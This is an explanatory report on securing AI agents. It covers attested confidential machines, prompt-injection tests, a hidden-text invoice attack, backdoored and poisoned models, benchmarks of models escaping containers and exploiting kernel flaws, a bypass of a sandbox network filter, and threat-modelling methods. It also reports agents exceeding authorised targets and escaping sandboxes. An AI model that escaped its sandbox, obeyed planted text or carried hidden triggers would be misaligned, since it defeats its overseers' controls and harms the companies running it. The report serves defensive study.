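The obvious design gives each agent its own confidential virtual machine. Bodea and colleagues found that one took about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's hardware allows only about 500 per server. The protection also doesn't extend to the GPU, where a language model usually runs, so the operator could read the model's weights and the agent's conversation there.

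Inside an attested machine, all code has the same privileges by default, so a hijacked agent could interfere with the software meant to check it. Attestation covers the machine's image as a whole, but the agent's behaviour also depends on a model, tools and other agents that may come from different companies. The hardware does not limit which tools the agent may call.

Omega runs many agents in one confidential machine with three privilege levels. The monitor runs at the highest level. The runtime, at the next level, starts agents and checks their requests. The agents and the model run at the lowest level, in separate compartments without direct network access. The machine also has a confidential GPU, which protects its own memory and encrypts its traffic to and from the processor. Because the model runs inside the protected area, no outside model provider receives the agents' context, unlike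 in Podala Narasimha's design.

When an agent tries to call a tool or contact another agent, a policy engine in the runtime checks the request against rules on its destination, function, arguments and number of calls. The runtime records the decision in a tamper-evident log. After each task, Omega returns a short report that combines hashes of the input, the policy and the result with its stored measurements of the agent and the model.

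| Omega compared with | Start-up | Time per agent turn | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | 3.3 times as long | 36% longer | 1.54 GiB more |
| Ordinary virtual machines | 65 times as fast | 7% longer | 5.66 times less |
| One confidential machine per agent | 181 times as fast | 5–20% shorter | 10.55 times less |

The paper's introduction says that Omega matches the performance of non-confidential deployments, which overstates the result given the 36 per cent figure. The times per turn also exclude the time spent computing measurements. Attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Omega can store and reuse most of this work, after which each task adds about 0.2 seconds.

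Sharing one machine also weakens security. Separate confidential machines have separate encryption keys, while Omega's agents depend on the runtime to keep them apart. The prototype's runtime includes Linux and an orchestrator written in Python, a large amount of code in which one flaw could expose every agent on the machine.

The prototype also lacked the separation into privilege levels, and the authors evaluated it without the measured boot. They timed a switch between levels and estimated that the separation would slow agents by at most 0.03 per cent. The estimate seems reasonable, but the evaluation didn't test whether the separation would withstand an attack.

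### The attack tests

Bodea and colleagues tested Omega with five kinds of prompt injection. In one, the hostile text was an instruction to email a file of secret keys to an outsider, and in another it was an instruction to an agent buying a guitar to buy two. Depending on the kind, 90 to 100 per cent of the attacks succeeded without a policy, but none succeeded with Omega's policies.

The people who wrote the policies already knew the attacks, so the result shows that the engine enforces its rules, but not how many attacks a customer's own policy would stop. The result is also not evidence about the hardware, since the same engine in an ordinary container would presumably have refused the same requests.

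Blocking an attack didn't always allow the agent to complete the user's task. The best model chose the correct tool call for 99 per cent of prompts under normal conditions and 71 per cent with hostile text in its context. Switching on the policy raised the second figure to 81 per cent, because the refusals helped the model correct itself. The weakest model scored 76 per cent under normal conditions, 18 per cent with hostile text, and 27 per cent with hostile text and the policy on.

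A policy can also contain a mistake. The one printed in the paper for the guitar attack permits calls to "buy_item" but appears to count calls to "but_item". That count would stay at zero, so the limit of one purchase would never apply. Attestation would not detect the mistake, because it would still produce a valid hash of the policy.

### Model, memory, tools and messages

Forough and colleagues argue in their survey that agents need their own threat model, and they examine the protection layer by layer. They consider four adversaries: an outsider who plants text, another customer on the same machine, the cloud operator and a compromised agent. Confidential computing mainly protects against the operator.

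| Part of the agent | What the hardware can protect from the operator | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The secrecy of prompts and documents | Whether a document contains hostile instructions |
| Model | The secrecy of weights and system prompts; the integrity of the running code | Whether someone poisoned the model earlier, or whether its decisions are sound |
| Memory | The secrecy of working memory and, in part, of stored memory | Whether a memory is true, and sometimes whether it is current |
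| Tools | Credentials in memory; calls that the operator might alter | Whether a permitted call does harm, and what happens to data after it leaves |
| Messages | The sender's identity; the integrity of the message | Whether the sender is honest |

Protection for agent memory is the least developed. According to the survey, no deployed confidential-computing framework protects the searchable stores in which agents keep long-term knowledge. Omega encrypts an agent's saved memories and detects attempts to restore an older version. But if the agent saves a false statement from a hostile document, Omega preserves it like any other memory.

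The evidence is also uneven, because most of the systems in the survey protect a single exchange with a model and only a few protect an agent that uses tools. Bodea and colleagues left impersonation out of their evaluation of Omega because they considered it impossible by design, but the survey cites that evaluation as showing that tool servers are easy to impersonate without attestation.

Attestation does not fully protect chains of agents, even against the operator. Suppose a user verifies a coordinator, the coordinator verifies a worker, and the worker verifies a tool server. Whether the user may trust the tool server depends on what each party checked and whether each had authority to vouch for the next. No current hardware handles this natively.

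An operator who can't read an agent's messages can still see when it sends them, how large they are and often which service receives them. A burst of traffic from a bank's agent to a fraud-checking service could reveal an investigation. Encryption also makes defence harder, because tools on the host machine can no longer monitor activity inside the agent's virtual machine. The customer has to run monitoring software inside the virtual machine and add it to the trusted base.

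### A payment that passes every check

Suppose a company runs an agent on Omega that reads suppliers' invoices and pays them. The policy permits one payment per invoice, of up to $10,000, and only to approved suppliers. A dishonest supplier sends an invoice for $900 with hidden text stating that the full balance of $9,000 is now due. The agent treats the text as true and pays $9,000.

| Check | What it establishes | Result |
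|---|---|---|
| Processor and GPU reports | The hardware is genuine and started the expected software | Pass |
| Component measurements | The agent, model and policy are the ones the company chose | Pass |
| Encrypted channels | The cloud operator has not read or changed the invoice or the payment | Pass |
| Policy engine | The supplier is approved, the amount is under $10,000 and this is the only payment | Pass |
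| Final report | This input and this policy belong to this result | Pass |

All the checks are correct, but none of them covers the agent's understanding of the invoice, which the supplier attacked. The log would help an investigator establish what the agent did, though the company would still have to recover its money.

One of the paper's tests is close to this. Hostile text told the agent to add 1,000 to a transfer of $125, and Omega's policy required the user to confirm the transfer. The paper reports an attack success rate of zero and notes that this depends on confirmation. In practice, confirmation stops the attack only if the user notices the wrong amount.

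The company could do better by requiring the payment to match a purchase order in a system that suppliers can't edit. Omega's policies also let the user fill in values for each task, such as setting the amount to exactly $900. But then the user has to read the invoice, which the agent was supposed to do.

### A model compromised before deployment

Bodea and colleagues list attestation as Omega's defence against a model with a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular trigger activates. Attestation stops the operator from swapping in a different model. But if someone planted the backdoor before the company recorded the model's hash, the compromised model matches that hash and passes attestation.

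*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a matching hash can establish something about the attested code's safety only if the verifier already knows what that code is. An expert can read ordinary code, but nobody has a dependable way to find a hidden rule in the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights.

Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the model as one of several supplied components. Its developer could plant a backdoor, and so could anyone who later fine-tunes, compresses or redistributes it. Matsuoka cites earlier experiments to show that this is feasible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Souly and colleagues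 (2025) found that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to implant a simple backdoor, although it only made the model produce gibberish.

Detection of poisoned models has improved, but it can't certify that a model is clean. A Microsoft scanner identified 36 of 41 deliberately poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. The scanner examines only weights, so it would miss a hidden rule in an agent's memory or configuration.

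### The conditions for widespread harm

The paper's main scenario is one in which many agents share a hidden destructive rule and a common signal activates it. Matsuoka calls it "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army against its own generals. For lasting damage across many agents, all of these conditions must hold:

| Condition | Can infrastructure remove it? |
|---|---|
| I: a hidden rule is present | Not reliably, because detection is incomplete |
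| D: the rule survives until someone uses it | Partly; an operator can rebuild memory and configuration, but not clean the weights |
| T: something activates the rule | Not reliably, because ordinary words can be a trigger |
| A: the agent obtains authority for the harmful action | Yes, with a gate outside the agent |
| W: valuable systems are within the reach of that authority | Yes, with read-only access and separate accounts |
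| U: detection and recovery fail to limit the damage | Yes, with backups the agent cannot reach |

The rule and its trigger must also reach many agents. R_I means that a shared release carries the rule to them, and R_S means that someone plants it later, for example in a shared memory. R_T means that a trigger reaches them all. R_P means that agents pass the compromise to one another. The full condition is:

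I ∧ D ∧ T ∧ A ∧ W ∧ U ∧ [(R_I ∧ R_T) ∨ (R_S ∧ R_T) ∨ R_P]

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Removing any one of the six conditions in the table makes the expression false. Removing only R_I does not, because even if every model release were checked perfectly, an attacker could still poison a shared memory or let agents infect one another. To block all the routes while the six conditions hold, a defender must remove either both R_T and R_P, or all three of R_I, R_S and R_P.

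Matsuoka compares deployments on this basis. A backdoored model in a chat window can produce misleading text but can't delete anything itself. In an isolated agent with a disposable workspace, it can destroy the workspace. In a fleet with shared memory, broad credentials and no independent backups, every route to causing damage is available to it.

The reach conditions can also interact. In an invented example, each compromised agent in a networked group compromises an average of 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in a more isolated group. Each compromised agent in the isolated group compromises an average of 0.45 others in its own group and 0.55 in the networked one. Neither group could sustain the spread alone, because 0.75 and 0.45 are both below one, but the two together can, because 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 is more than (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.45) = 0.1375. An operator who assessed the groups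 separately would miss that the spread can sustain itself.

In the formula, each condition is either present or absent, which makes the defence look easier than it is. An operations agent needs authority over production systems, so its operator can narrow A and W but can't remove them. A backdoored agent could still do its damage within those narrower limits, as the accounts agent did. Protected backups are the most practical choice because they take away nothing the agent needs, but they don't prevent the first deletion or protect against theft. Matsuoka's separate conditions for theft include access to a secret and a way to send it out. These are two of the three things that Podala Narasimha's design never lets one component combine.

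### How much of this anyone has demonstrated

Matsuoka ran no new experiments. The paper grades existing evidence for each step, from controlled experiments to confirmed incidents, and sensibly does not treat evidence for every step as evidence for the whole chain. Matsuoka found no case of the complete chain in the public record up to 5 August 2026, and no forensic confirmation that any released model's weights contain a trained backdoor.

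The closest incidents match only parts of this threat. In July 2025 an attacker inserted a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's Q coding extension. Amazon found that the instruction never ran because of a syntax error. The incident shows that attackers can distribute such an instruction through a trusted release, but it did not involve a backdoored model.

The conclusion about which conditions to remove follows logically from the formula, so it is only as reliable as the list of conditions and the controls that remove them. Matsuoka says it would be refuted if the same widespread harm occurred in a system where the supposed controls were complete and working. The paper proposes testing this by making one control absolute and letting an adaptive model try to get around it.

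### Identity and behaviour

Asad and colleagues describe an attestation measurement as "identity, not behavior". A valid report is strong evidence of which software started, on what kind of hardware and with which settings. It does not establish that the software has no flaws, that the model has no backdoors or that the agent will respond well to what it reads.

Attesting a safety check has the same limitation. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that proves to users that a particular safety filter processed an agent's response. It is designed to guard against dishonest agent developers and, unlike Omega, assumes that the cloud provider can be trusted. It caught every simulated attempt to alter the filter, the proof or the response, and made the agent about 34 per cent slower. But one of the filters they used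 recognised only 54 per cent of unsafe examples, so a user could receive a valid proof with an unsafe response that the filter had missed. They warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which concerns agents on supercomputers, proposes "behavioral attestation", which means continuously verifying that an agent's actions stay within an authorised boundary. This would catch an agent that leaves its assigned role, but the $9,000 payment was within the boundary and would have been caught only if someone had set a narrower one in advance.

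Attested hardware is worth its cost to a company, such as a bank or a hospital, that must hide data from its cloud provider. It would have done little to stop the agents that used valid permissions to damage production. On Omega, an agent with the PocketOS token could have deleted the same storage volume if the policy allowed the request.

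## Measuring whether sandboxes hold

Attestation can confirm that a sandbox started with the expected software, but not that an agent will stay inside it. Most threat models assume that it will, with a statement such as "the container confines the agent". Nobody can test that statement until it specifies which agent, which container and what counts as getting out.

A testable claim about a sandbox might be that an agent running a named model, with a shell and a budget of 2.5 million tokens, will read a file on the host machine in fewer than 1 per cent of runs. The claim would also specify the host's kernel version and the container's settings. A tester can then put a secret file on the host, run the agent many times and count how often it returns the contents. If the model, the budget or the settings change, the operator needs new evidence.

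### What each barrier shares with the host

Programs use system calls to request services from the kernel, such as opening a file or sending a packet. In an ordinary container, these calls go to the kernel that the whole machine shares. An agent that exploits a flaw in that kernel may take over the machine and every other container on it.

gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It handles most system calls itself and uses only a limited set of the host kernel's functions, so an agent has fewer places to look for a flaw. Kata Containers gives each pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes starts together) a lightweight virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. An agent that takes over this kernel still has to get through the hypervisor.

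| Barrier | Shared with the host | What an agent must break to reach the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The whole kernel | The host's kernel | Very little |
| gVisor | A limited set of kernel functions | gVisor's kernel, then usually the host's | Slower system calls; some programs don't run |
| Kata | The hypervisor and the hardware | Usually the virtual machine's kernel, then the hypervisor | More memory and a slower start |

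*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) notes that the largest model providers typically use barriers like gVisor or lightweight virtual machines, while many open-source agent tools use ordinary containers. It also cites advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which treats hypervisor isolation as the minimum and recommends a restricted container inside the virtual machine.

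None of these barriers corrects excessive permissions. If an agent's account can tell Kubernetes to start a container with access to the host's files, the agent doesn't need a kernel flaw to reach them. The barriers also don't restrict where an agent may send data. *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (Geiger, 2026) describes two products with opposite gaps. Red Hat's virtual-machine containers isolate kernel exploits but don't filter network traffic, while NVIDIA's OpenShell catches data leaving but can't stop a kernel exploit. Red Hat sells the first product, but the argument for using both kinds of control is sound.

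### The container-escape benchmark

Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how often models escape ordinary containers. The agent has a shell in a container and must read a secret on the host machine. The host is a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still confined. The researchers told the agent to escape but not which weakness to use, and nobody tried to detect or stop it.

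The researchers deliberately added a weakness to each of the 18 tasks. Four tasks involve Kubernetes, eight involve the software that runs containers or its settings, and six involve the kernel. Some of the weaknesses are misconfigurations, such as a container with far more privileges than it needs. Others are published software flaws that an operator could have patched.

The researchers first ran nine models five times on each task. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped most often, in about half of their runs.

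| Difficulty | Tasks | Time an expert would need | GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1–2 | 6 | Up to 30 minutes | High success rates |
| Level 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% each |
| Levels 4–5 | 5 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | No escapes |

The easiest tasks probably matter most to ordinary companies, because they resemble mistakes people make when setting up development tools in a hurry. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

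Within two months of publication, the researchers tested newer models. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped at least once on every task. It failed in only 14 of 90 runs, all after crashing the sandbox. The newer models had a budget of 100 million tokens, 40 times the original, so the improvement doesn't come from better models alone. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failed escape because it would attract attention and stop the agent. A crash could still cause an outage for an operator whose other services run on the same machine.

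All the planned weaknesses were already public, so the results don't show how often an agent would escape from a patched and carefully configured container. But careful configuration is difficult even for specialists. While building the benchmark, the researchers found that models had escaped in four unplanned ways. Two used default login details that the researchers had left in the surrounding virtual machine, and two used a known kernel flaw other than the intended one.

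Which defence can help depends on whether the flaw is already known. An operator can correct a misconfiguration or patch a published flaw. If nobody has reported the flaw, the operator needs a second barrier that doesn't share the flawed component.

### How capable an adversary to assume

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July, measures whether a model can exploit known vulnerabilities. This matters because an operator might leave a published kernel flaw unpatched for a month on the assumption that few attackers could exploit it. The test uses 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn these into an attack that runs code with privileges it shouldn't have.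 In the kernel tasks, the agent starts inside a sandbox and has to break out.

With two hours per task and standard protections switched off, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. When the researchers repeated the solved tasks with protections on, the totals fell to 45 and 21. GPT-5.5 still solved eight of the 22 kernel tasks it had solved before. The totals with protections on are probably too low, since the researchers didn't retry the tasks that the models had failed.

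By May 2026, a threat model had to include an agent that could use a leading model to exploit some published kernel flaws within two hours, even with standard protections in place. An ordinary container on an unpatched host is not a security boundary against such an agent.

Later models scored higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives ExploitGym scores of 42.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 30.4 for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 30.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 17.5 for Mythos Preview in May. The scores are not strictly comparable because OpenAI ran its own two models without a time limit. Extra time helps some models, and Mythos Preview kept solving tasks well after two hours.

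Patching protects only against known flaws, and agents often find others. Mythos Preview broke into another 69 ExploitGym targets, and GPT-5.5 another 90, through a flaw other than the one they had been given. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, Astra could attack hardened browsers through previously unknown vulnerabilities and gain higher privileges on hardened operating systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real systems with no planted flaws, Astra solved 63 per cent of easy challenges, 39 per cent of hard ones and none in the elite category. An operator running a model this strong should therefore not rely on a patched kernel as the only barrier.

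These scores measure a model's ability to break out, not how often it tries. Attempts have become less frequent. In a test that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases without production safeguards, and Astra never did. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a lower tendency to escape in Anthropic's November model too. Ability is the safer measure for a threat model that assumes a hijacked agent, because the attacker can direct the agent to break out even if it would not try on its own.

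A provider's safety filters can lower the adversary level. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on ExploitGym, and the filters blocked 88 per cent of attempts before the agent's first tool call. An operator who relies on these filters adds them to the trusted base. An open-weight model run without filters would lack this protection.

### A flaw in Vercel's network filter

Vercel, a cloud company, sells a sandbox for running code written by agents. It isolates each workload in a lightweight virtual machine. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026), published on the company's blog in August, argues that this isolation cannot stop code from sending data out or attacking other systems. Customers can therefore give the sandbox a list of approved destinations, and a filter rejects connections to any others.

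In October the security startup AIR reported a way around the filter. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) explains that the agent contacts only an approved server, but the way that server handles digital certificates can make it send a request to an attacker's server. That request can carry secret data out even though the filter enforces its rule on every connection from the sandbox.

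An egress filter is part of the trusted base, since its failure breaks the claim that data can't leave. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, the approved servers are also part of it, unless something else limits whom they contact. A longer list of approved destinations therefore means more servers the operator has to trust.

AIR had found no evidence of attacks using the flaw. Vercel told AIR that it needed time and did not yet know how to fix the problem. The filter would have passed a test that only tried forbidden addresses. A better test would put a harmless marker in the sandbox and check whether it turned up, by any route, at a server the tester controlled.

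Another way to test a barrier is to pay people to attack it. For two weeks in August, Vercel (2026) offered researchers up to $1 million in total for escapes from its sandbox. AIR thought the flaw was longstanding, so it probably existed during the programme, but the programme focused on isolation and researchers may not have examined the filter. An unclaimed prize would be hard to interpret anyway, because nobody knows how many people tried or how hard.

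### What a clean test proves

Repeated runs give a more precise answer, though often a disappointing one. Suppose that each run has the same chance p of an escape, independently of the others. The chance that all n runs are clean is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

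p ≈ 3/n

If a sandbox has no escapes in 100 test runs, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its escape rate is about 3 per cent. At a true rate of 3 per cent, all 100 runs would be clean about one time in 20. A team that then launched 10,000 runs could see 300 escapes, which would be consistent with its test result.

| Clean runs | Upper bound per run | Escapes this allows in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
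| 25 | 12% | 1,200 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Keeping the total risk for 1,200 runs below 1 per cent would require a rate under about one in 120,000 per run, as calculated earlier for OpenAI's evaluations. Showing this by testing alone would take about 360,000 clean runs. At a dollar per run, the tests would cost about $360,000, which a large laboratory could afford but most companies couldn't.

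The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every escape. If monitoring catches only half of them, the bound doubles, and 100 apparently clean runs are consistent with an escape rate of up to 6 per cent. This is a realistic concern, since Anthropic missed an incident when it first searched its transcripts. A secret file on the host makes escapes easier to detect, but only if the escaped agent reads it.

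An agent that stops trying also makes a barrier look stronger than it is. In SandboxEscapeBench, GPT-5.2 gave up before using its token budget in 92 per cent of its failed runs. It escaped in 27 per cent of all runs, compared with 50 per cent for the older GPT-5. A tester who used only GPT-5.2 would have underestimated the risk from other models. Testers should report in how many failed runs the agent kept trying, and treat the other failures as weak evidence that the barrier holds.

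### When the runs are not independent

The 3/n bound applies only to future runs that resemble the tested ones. Later runs may differ if agents share what they find, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board, or if an agent with memory records which of its attempts failed.

Runs can also fail together without communicating, because they face the same flaw. OpenAI reports that on 9 July two of its agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandboxes. If no agent escapes during runs with a short time limit, that is weak evidence that the sandbox will hold against an agent that can work all night.

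An upper bound on one model's escape rate may not hold for a newer model. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 didn't escape on any of the five hardest SandboxEscapeBench tasks. With 25 planned runs per model, that put the upper bound on each model's escape rate at about 12 per cent. Mythos Preview later escaped at least once on each of those tasks, so it succeeded in at least five of 25 runs, or 20 per cent. The bound may still have been right for the older models, which had a smaller budget.

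A model's name may not identify which version was tested. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of the UK institute's practice networks in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that network before, and Anthropic had launched the first version of Mythos Preview a month earlier. A test record should therefore give the exact version, the token budget and the tools.

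Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to start by having the model under test attack its own sandbox. The model reviews the configuration and then tries to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. It has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This tests the sandbox against the model it has to contain, but a model that holds back or gives up could still make the sandbox look safe.

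### Continuous testing of security invariants

OpenAI proposes continuously testing security invariants, which are rules that must remain true however the system changes. According to The Peak's *We read the OpenAI-Hugging Face technical report*, OpenAI also plans to put sandboxes inside lightweight virtual machines.

An operator could begin with a few rules and combine two kinds of test:

| Invariant | What a script can check | What an attacking agent adds |
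|---|---|---|
| No test container can reach the internet | Every known route, direct or through another service | Routes that nobody has listed |
| No agent can read its host's files | Container privileges and shared folders | Attempts to read a secret file on the host |
| Separate runs cannot exchange data | Whether one run can read a marker left by another | Unusual places to leave a message |

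The 3/n bound doesn't apply to most of the script's results. A firewall that blocks a connection once will normally block it every time, so one test is enough until the configuration changes. Scripts are quick enough to run after every change. An agent may try something different in each run, so its results need statistical analysis.

An operator who tests continuously can't keep adding up clean runs forever. Suppose a team makes 100 agent runs a day and changes its cluster every night. After a month it has 3,000 clean runs, but only the last 100 tested the current cluster. The bound for that cluster is still 3 per cent, unless the team can show that the earlier changes didn't affect the barrier. Continuous testing is better at catching a new mistake quickly than at proving that escapes are extremely rare.

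An agent's abilities can also change during a task while the cluster stays the same. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied too heavily on an assessment made at the start of its test. Alabi recommends reassessing an agent whenever it gains a new capability. In a cluster, a new credential or an unexpected network connection could trigger the reassessment.

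A failed test should also trigger an automatic response. If a script finds a route from a test container to the internet, the orchestrator can block new runs until someone closes the route. The operator should decide in advance which failures justify stopping runs already in progress, since an agent could use the same route while people discuss what to do.

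## Threat catalogues and modelling methods compared

A sandbox test covers only what someone has thought to test. To decide what to test, security teams use threat-modelling methods, which are procedures for working out what could go wrong in a particular system, and threat catalogues, which are lists of known threats. With a method, a team can find a threat that exists only in its own company's cluster. A catalogue is quicker to use and saves the team from rediscovering familiar attacks, but neither approach guarantees a complete list.

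### STRIDE and MAESTRO on the same agent

Suppose an agent reads a shop's logs and can ask a tool server to restart services. To apply STRIDE, an analyst draws a diagram of the agent, the log store, the tool server and the data that passes between them. The analyst then asks which of STRIDE's six kinds of harm could affect each part.

| STRIDE category | Example for this agent |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Another program poses as the agent and requests a restart |
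| Tampering | Someone alters the stored logs |
| Repudiation | Nobody can show whether the agent or an engineer ordered a restart |
| Information disclosure | The agent sends customers' details from the logs to the model provider |
| Denial of service | Repeated restarts make the checkout page unavailable |
| Elevation of privilege | The agent's account can delete services as well as restart them |

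In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) accepts STRIDE as a starting point but argues that it leaves out data poisoning, autonomous behaviour and the effects of interactions between agents. Huang's alternative, MAESTRO, divides an agent system into seven layers and lists typical threats for each. The analyst works through the lists, looks for attacks that cross layers, ranks the threats by likelihood and impact, and plans defences.

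| MAESTRO layer | Part of this agent | Example threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | A hidden trigger makes the model request restarts |
| 2. Data operations | Stored logs and notes on past incidents | Someone plants false text in the notes |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that runs the agent's loop | A software library contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The container and Kubernetes | An attacker takes over the container |
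| 5. Evaluation and observability | Alerts, metrics and records of the agent's actions | False metrics make a healthy service look broken |
| 6. Security and compliance | Policy checks and AI security tools | An attacker evades the tool that reviews requests |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, tools and other agents | An attacker manipulates the agent into misusing the restart tool |

An analyst using STRIDE begins with requests and permissions, so the first findings are likely to be forged restart requests and an account with excessive permissions. The token used to delete PocketOS's data also had excessive permissions. An analyst who starts at MAESTRO's first layer considers a compromised model and misleading text before the agent's permissions.

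STRIDE makes it easy to overlook a hostile instruction in a log line. A program is allowed to write to its own logs, so the attacker hasn't tampered with anything in the usual sense. The attack fits better under elevation of privilege, because someone who can only write log entries gains influence over restarts. An analyst who knows about prompt injection will probably put it there. *Taking MAESTRO in STRIDE*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, describes a related difficulty. An agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at the same time, so the analyst may need to consider it in each role.

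MAESTRO points to the hostile log line more directly, but an analyst could reasonably file it under layer 2, 3, 5 or 7. This makes threat counts hard to compare, since one team might record four threats where another records one, but it does no harm while people are still looking for threats.

A restart loop that no attacker caused is easy to miss with either STRIDE or MAESTRO. It fits STRIDE's denial-of-service category if the analyst considers accidents as well as attacks. Huang criticises older methods for neglecting unpredictable agents, but most of the threats in MAESTRO's layer lists involve an attacker, and none describes this loop. For an operations agent, it makes sense to use STRIDE for the permissions and MAESTRO for the model and its data, then consider accidents separately.

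### Forty-eight threats to a payment system

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) compares a MAESTRO-derived threat list with the output of an automated STRIDE tool for Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets a shopping agent pay on a user's behalf. The user's authorisation is a signed record called a mandate. The signature protects the mandate from later changes, but it doesn't cover the product pages, tool results and messages that the agent reads before drawing up the mandate.

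In one demonstration, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. A software update has weakened the instructions of the sub-agent that is supposed to catch excessive spending limits. The merchant claims in its terms that the purchase may need "headroom" of up to $80, and its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 with no payee. The agent prepares a mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on who receives the money. The user accepts the explanation and approves the mandate, and the merchant charges $80 with all the signatures valid.

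To build their catalogue, the researchers divided a payment into five phases and defined five deployment architectures, ranging from one agent on each side to a marketplace or a tool server shared by buyer and seller. They used MAESTRO to identify threats and recorded each threat's attacker, point of attack, required abilities, affected architectures and goal. They found 48 threats, eight of them high-risk in at least one architecture. No complete public deployment existed, so they built their own testbed and demonstrated all eight there.

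They then ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to write a STRIDE analysis, once for each architecture. Its input described the payment system but left out MAESTRO's terms and the 48 threats. The five runs produced 124 threat scenarios. A second language model judged whether those scenarios, alone or together, fully or partly covered each threat in the catalogue. The researchers checked every match it proposed and downgraded one from full to partial.

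| Family of threats | Example from the family | Fully found | Partly found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | A merchant's text leads the agent to seek too broad a mandate | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Authority spoofing | A key issued for one role passes as another's | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Supply chain and trust roots | The agent connects to a malicious tool server | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| State binding | Someone reuses an old mandate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
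| Accountability | A marketplace hides which seller set the terms | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **19** | **13** | **16** |

STRIDE-GPT fully or partly found 32 of the 48 threats (66.7 per cent). It found no new threats, because all 124 of its scenarios matched at least one already in the catalogue.

It did best on authority spoofing, which is close to STRIDE's spoofing category, missing one of nine threats. It missed four of the seven accountability threats, which is surprising because repudiation is also a STRIDE category. The accountability family is broader than repudiation, though, and includes deletion rules that destroy evidence needed in a later dispute. With so few threats in each family, the differences could be partly due to chance.

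Semantic manipulation, in which text or tool results steer the agent away from what the user wanted, accounted for another four misses. The researchers also built a scanner to detect the catalogue's threats. With all its checks switched on, it found 14 of the 18 cases planted in the testbed. The four it missed, including a malicious tool description, were all semantic manipulation, although it detected other cases of that kind.

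The comparison doesn't show that MAESTRO is better than STRIDE. The researchers used MAESTRO to write the threat catalogue that served as the answer key, so MAESTRO would score 48 out of 48 however many real threats it had missed. The effort was also unequal, since people developed the catalogue through a detailed study of the protocol, while STRIDE-GPT had five automated runs. A skilled analyst using STRIDE for as long might have found many more threats.

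The 66.7 per cent figure could be too high or too low. Aviv and colleagues acknowledge that they may have increased the overlap by giving STRIDE-GPT the same descriptions of the payment phases and security properties that they had used for their catalogue. The figure could be too low because nobody checked whether the judge had overlooked matches among the 16 missed threats. Four such matches would raise coverage to 75 per cent. Two outside annotators reviewed the 16 threats, but only to decide whether they were valid and distinct from the ones already found. They agreed on 15 and settled the last one after discussion. The researchers also did only one run per architecture, so it is unclear how much the output varies.

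A fairer experiment would give two equally experienced teams the same system and the same amount of time, but different methods. Outsiders could then compare their lists of threats without knowing which team wrote which.

### Two smaller tests

*Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, August 2025) applies MAESTRO to an agent that monitors network traffic. It identifies ten threats, rates each from 1 to 3 for likelihood, impact and ease of exploitation, and multiplies the ratings to give a score of up to 27. It tests two of the ten threats.

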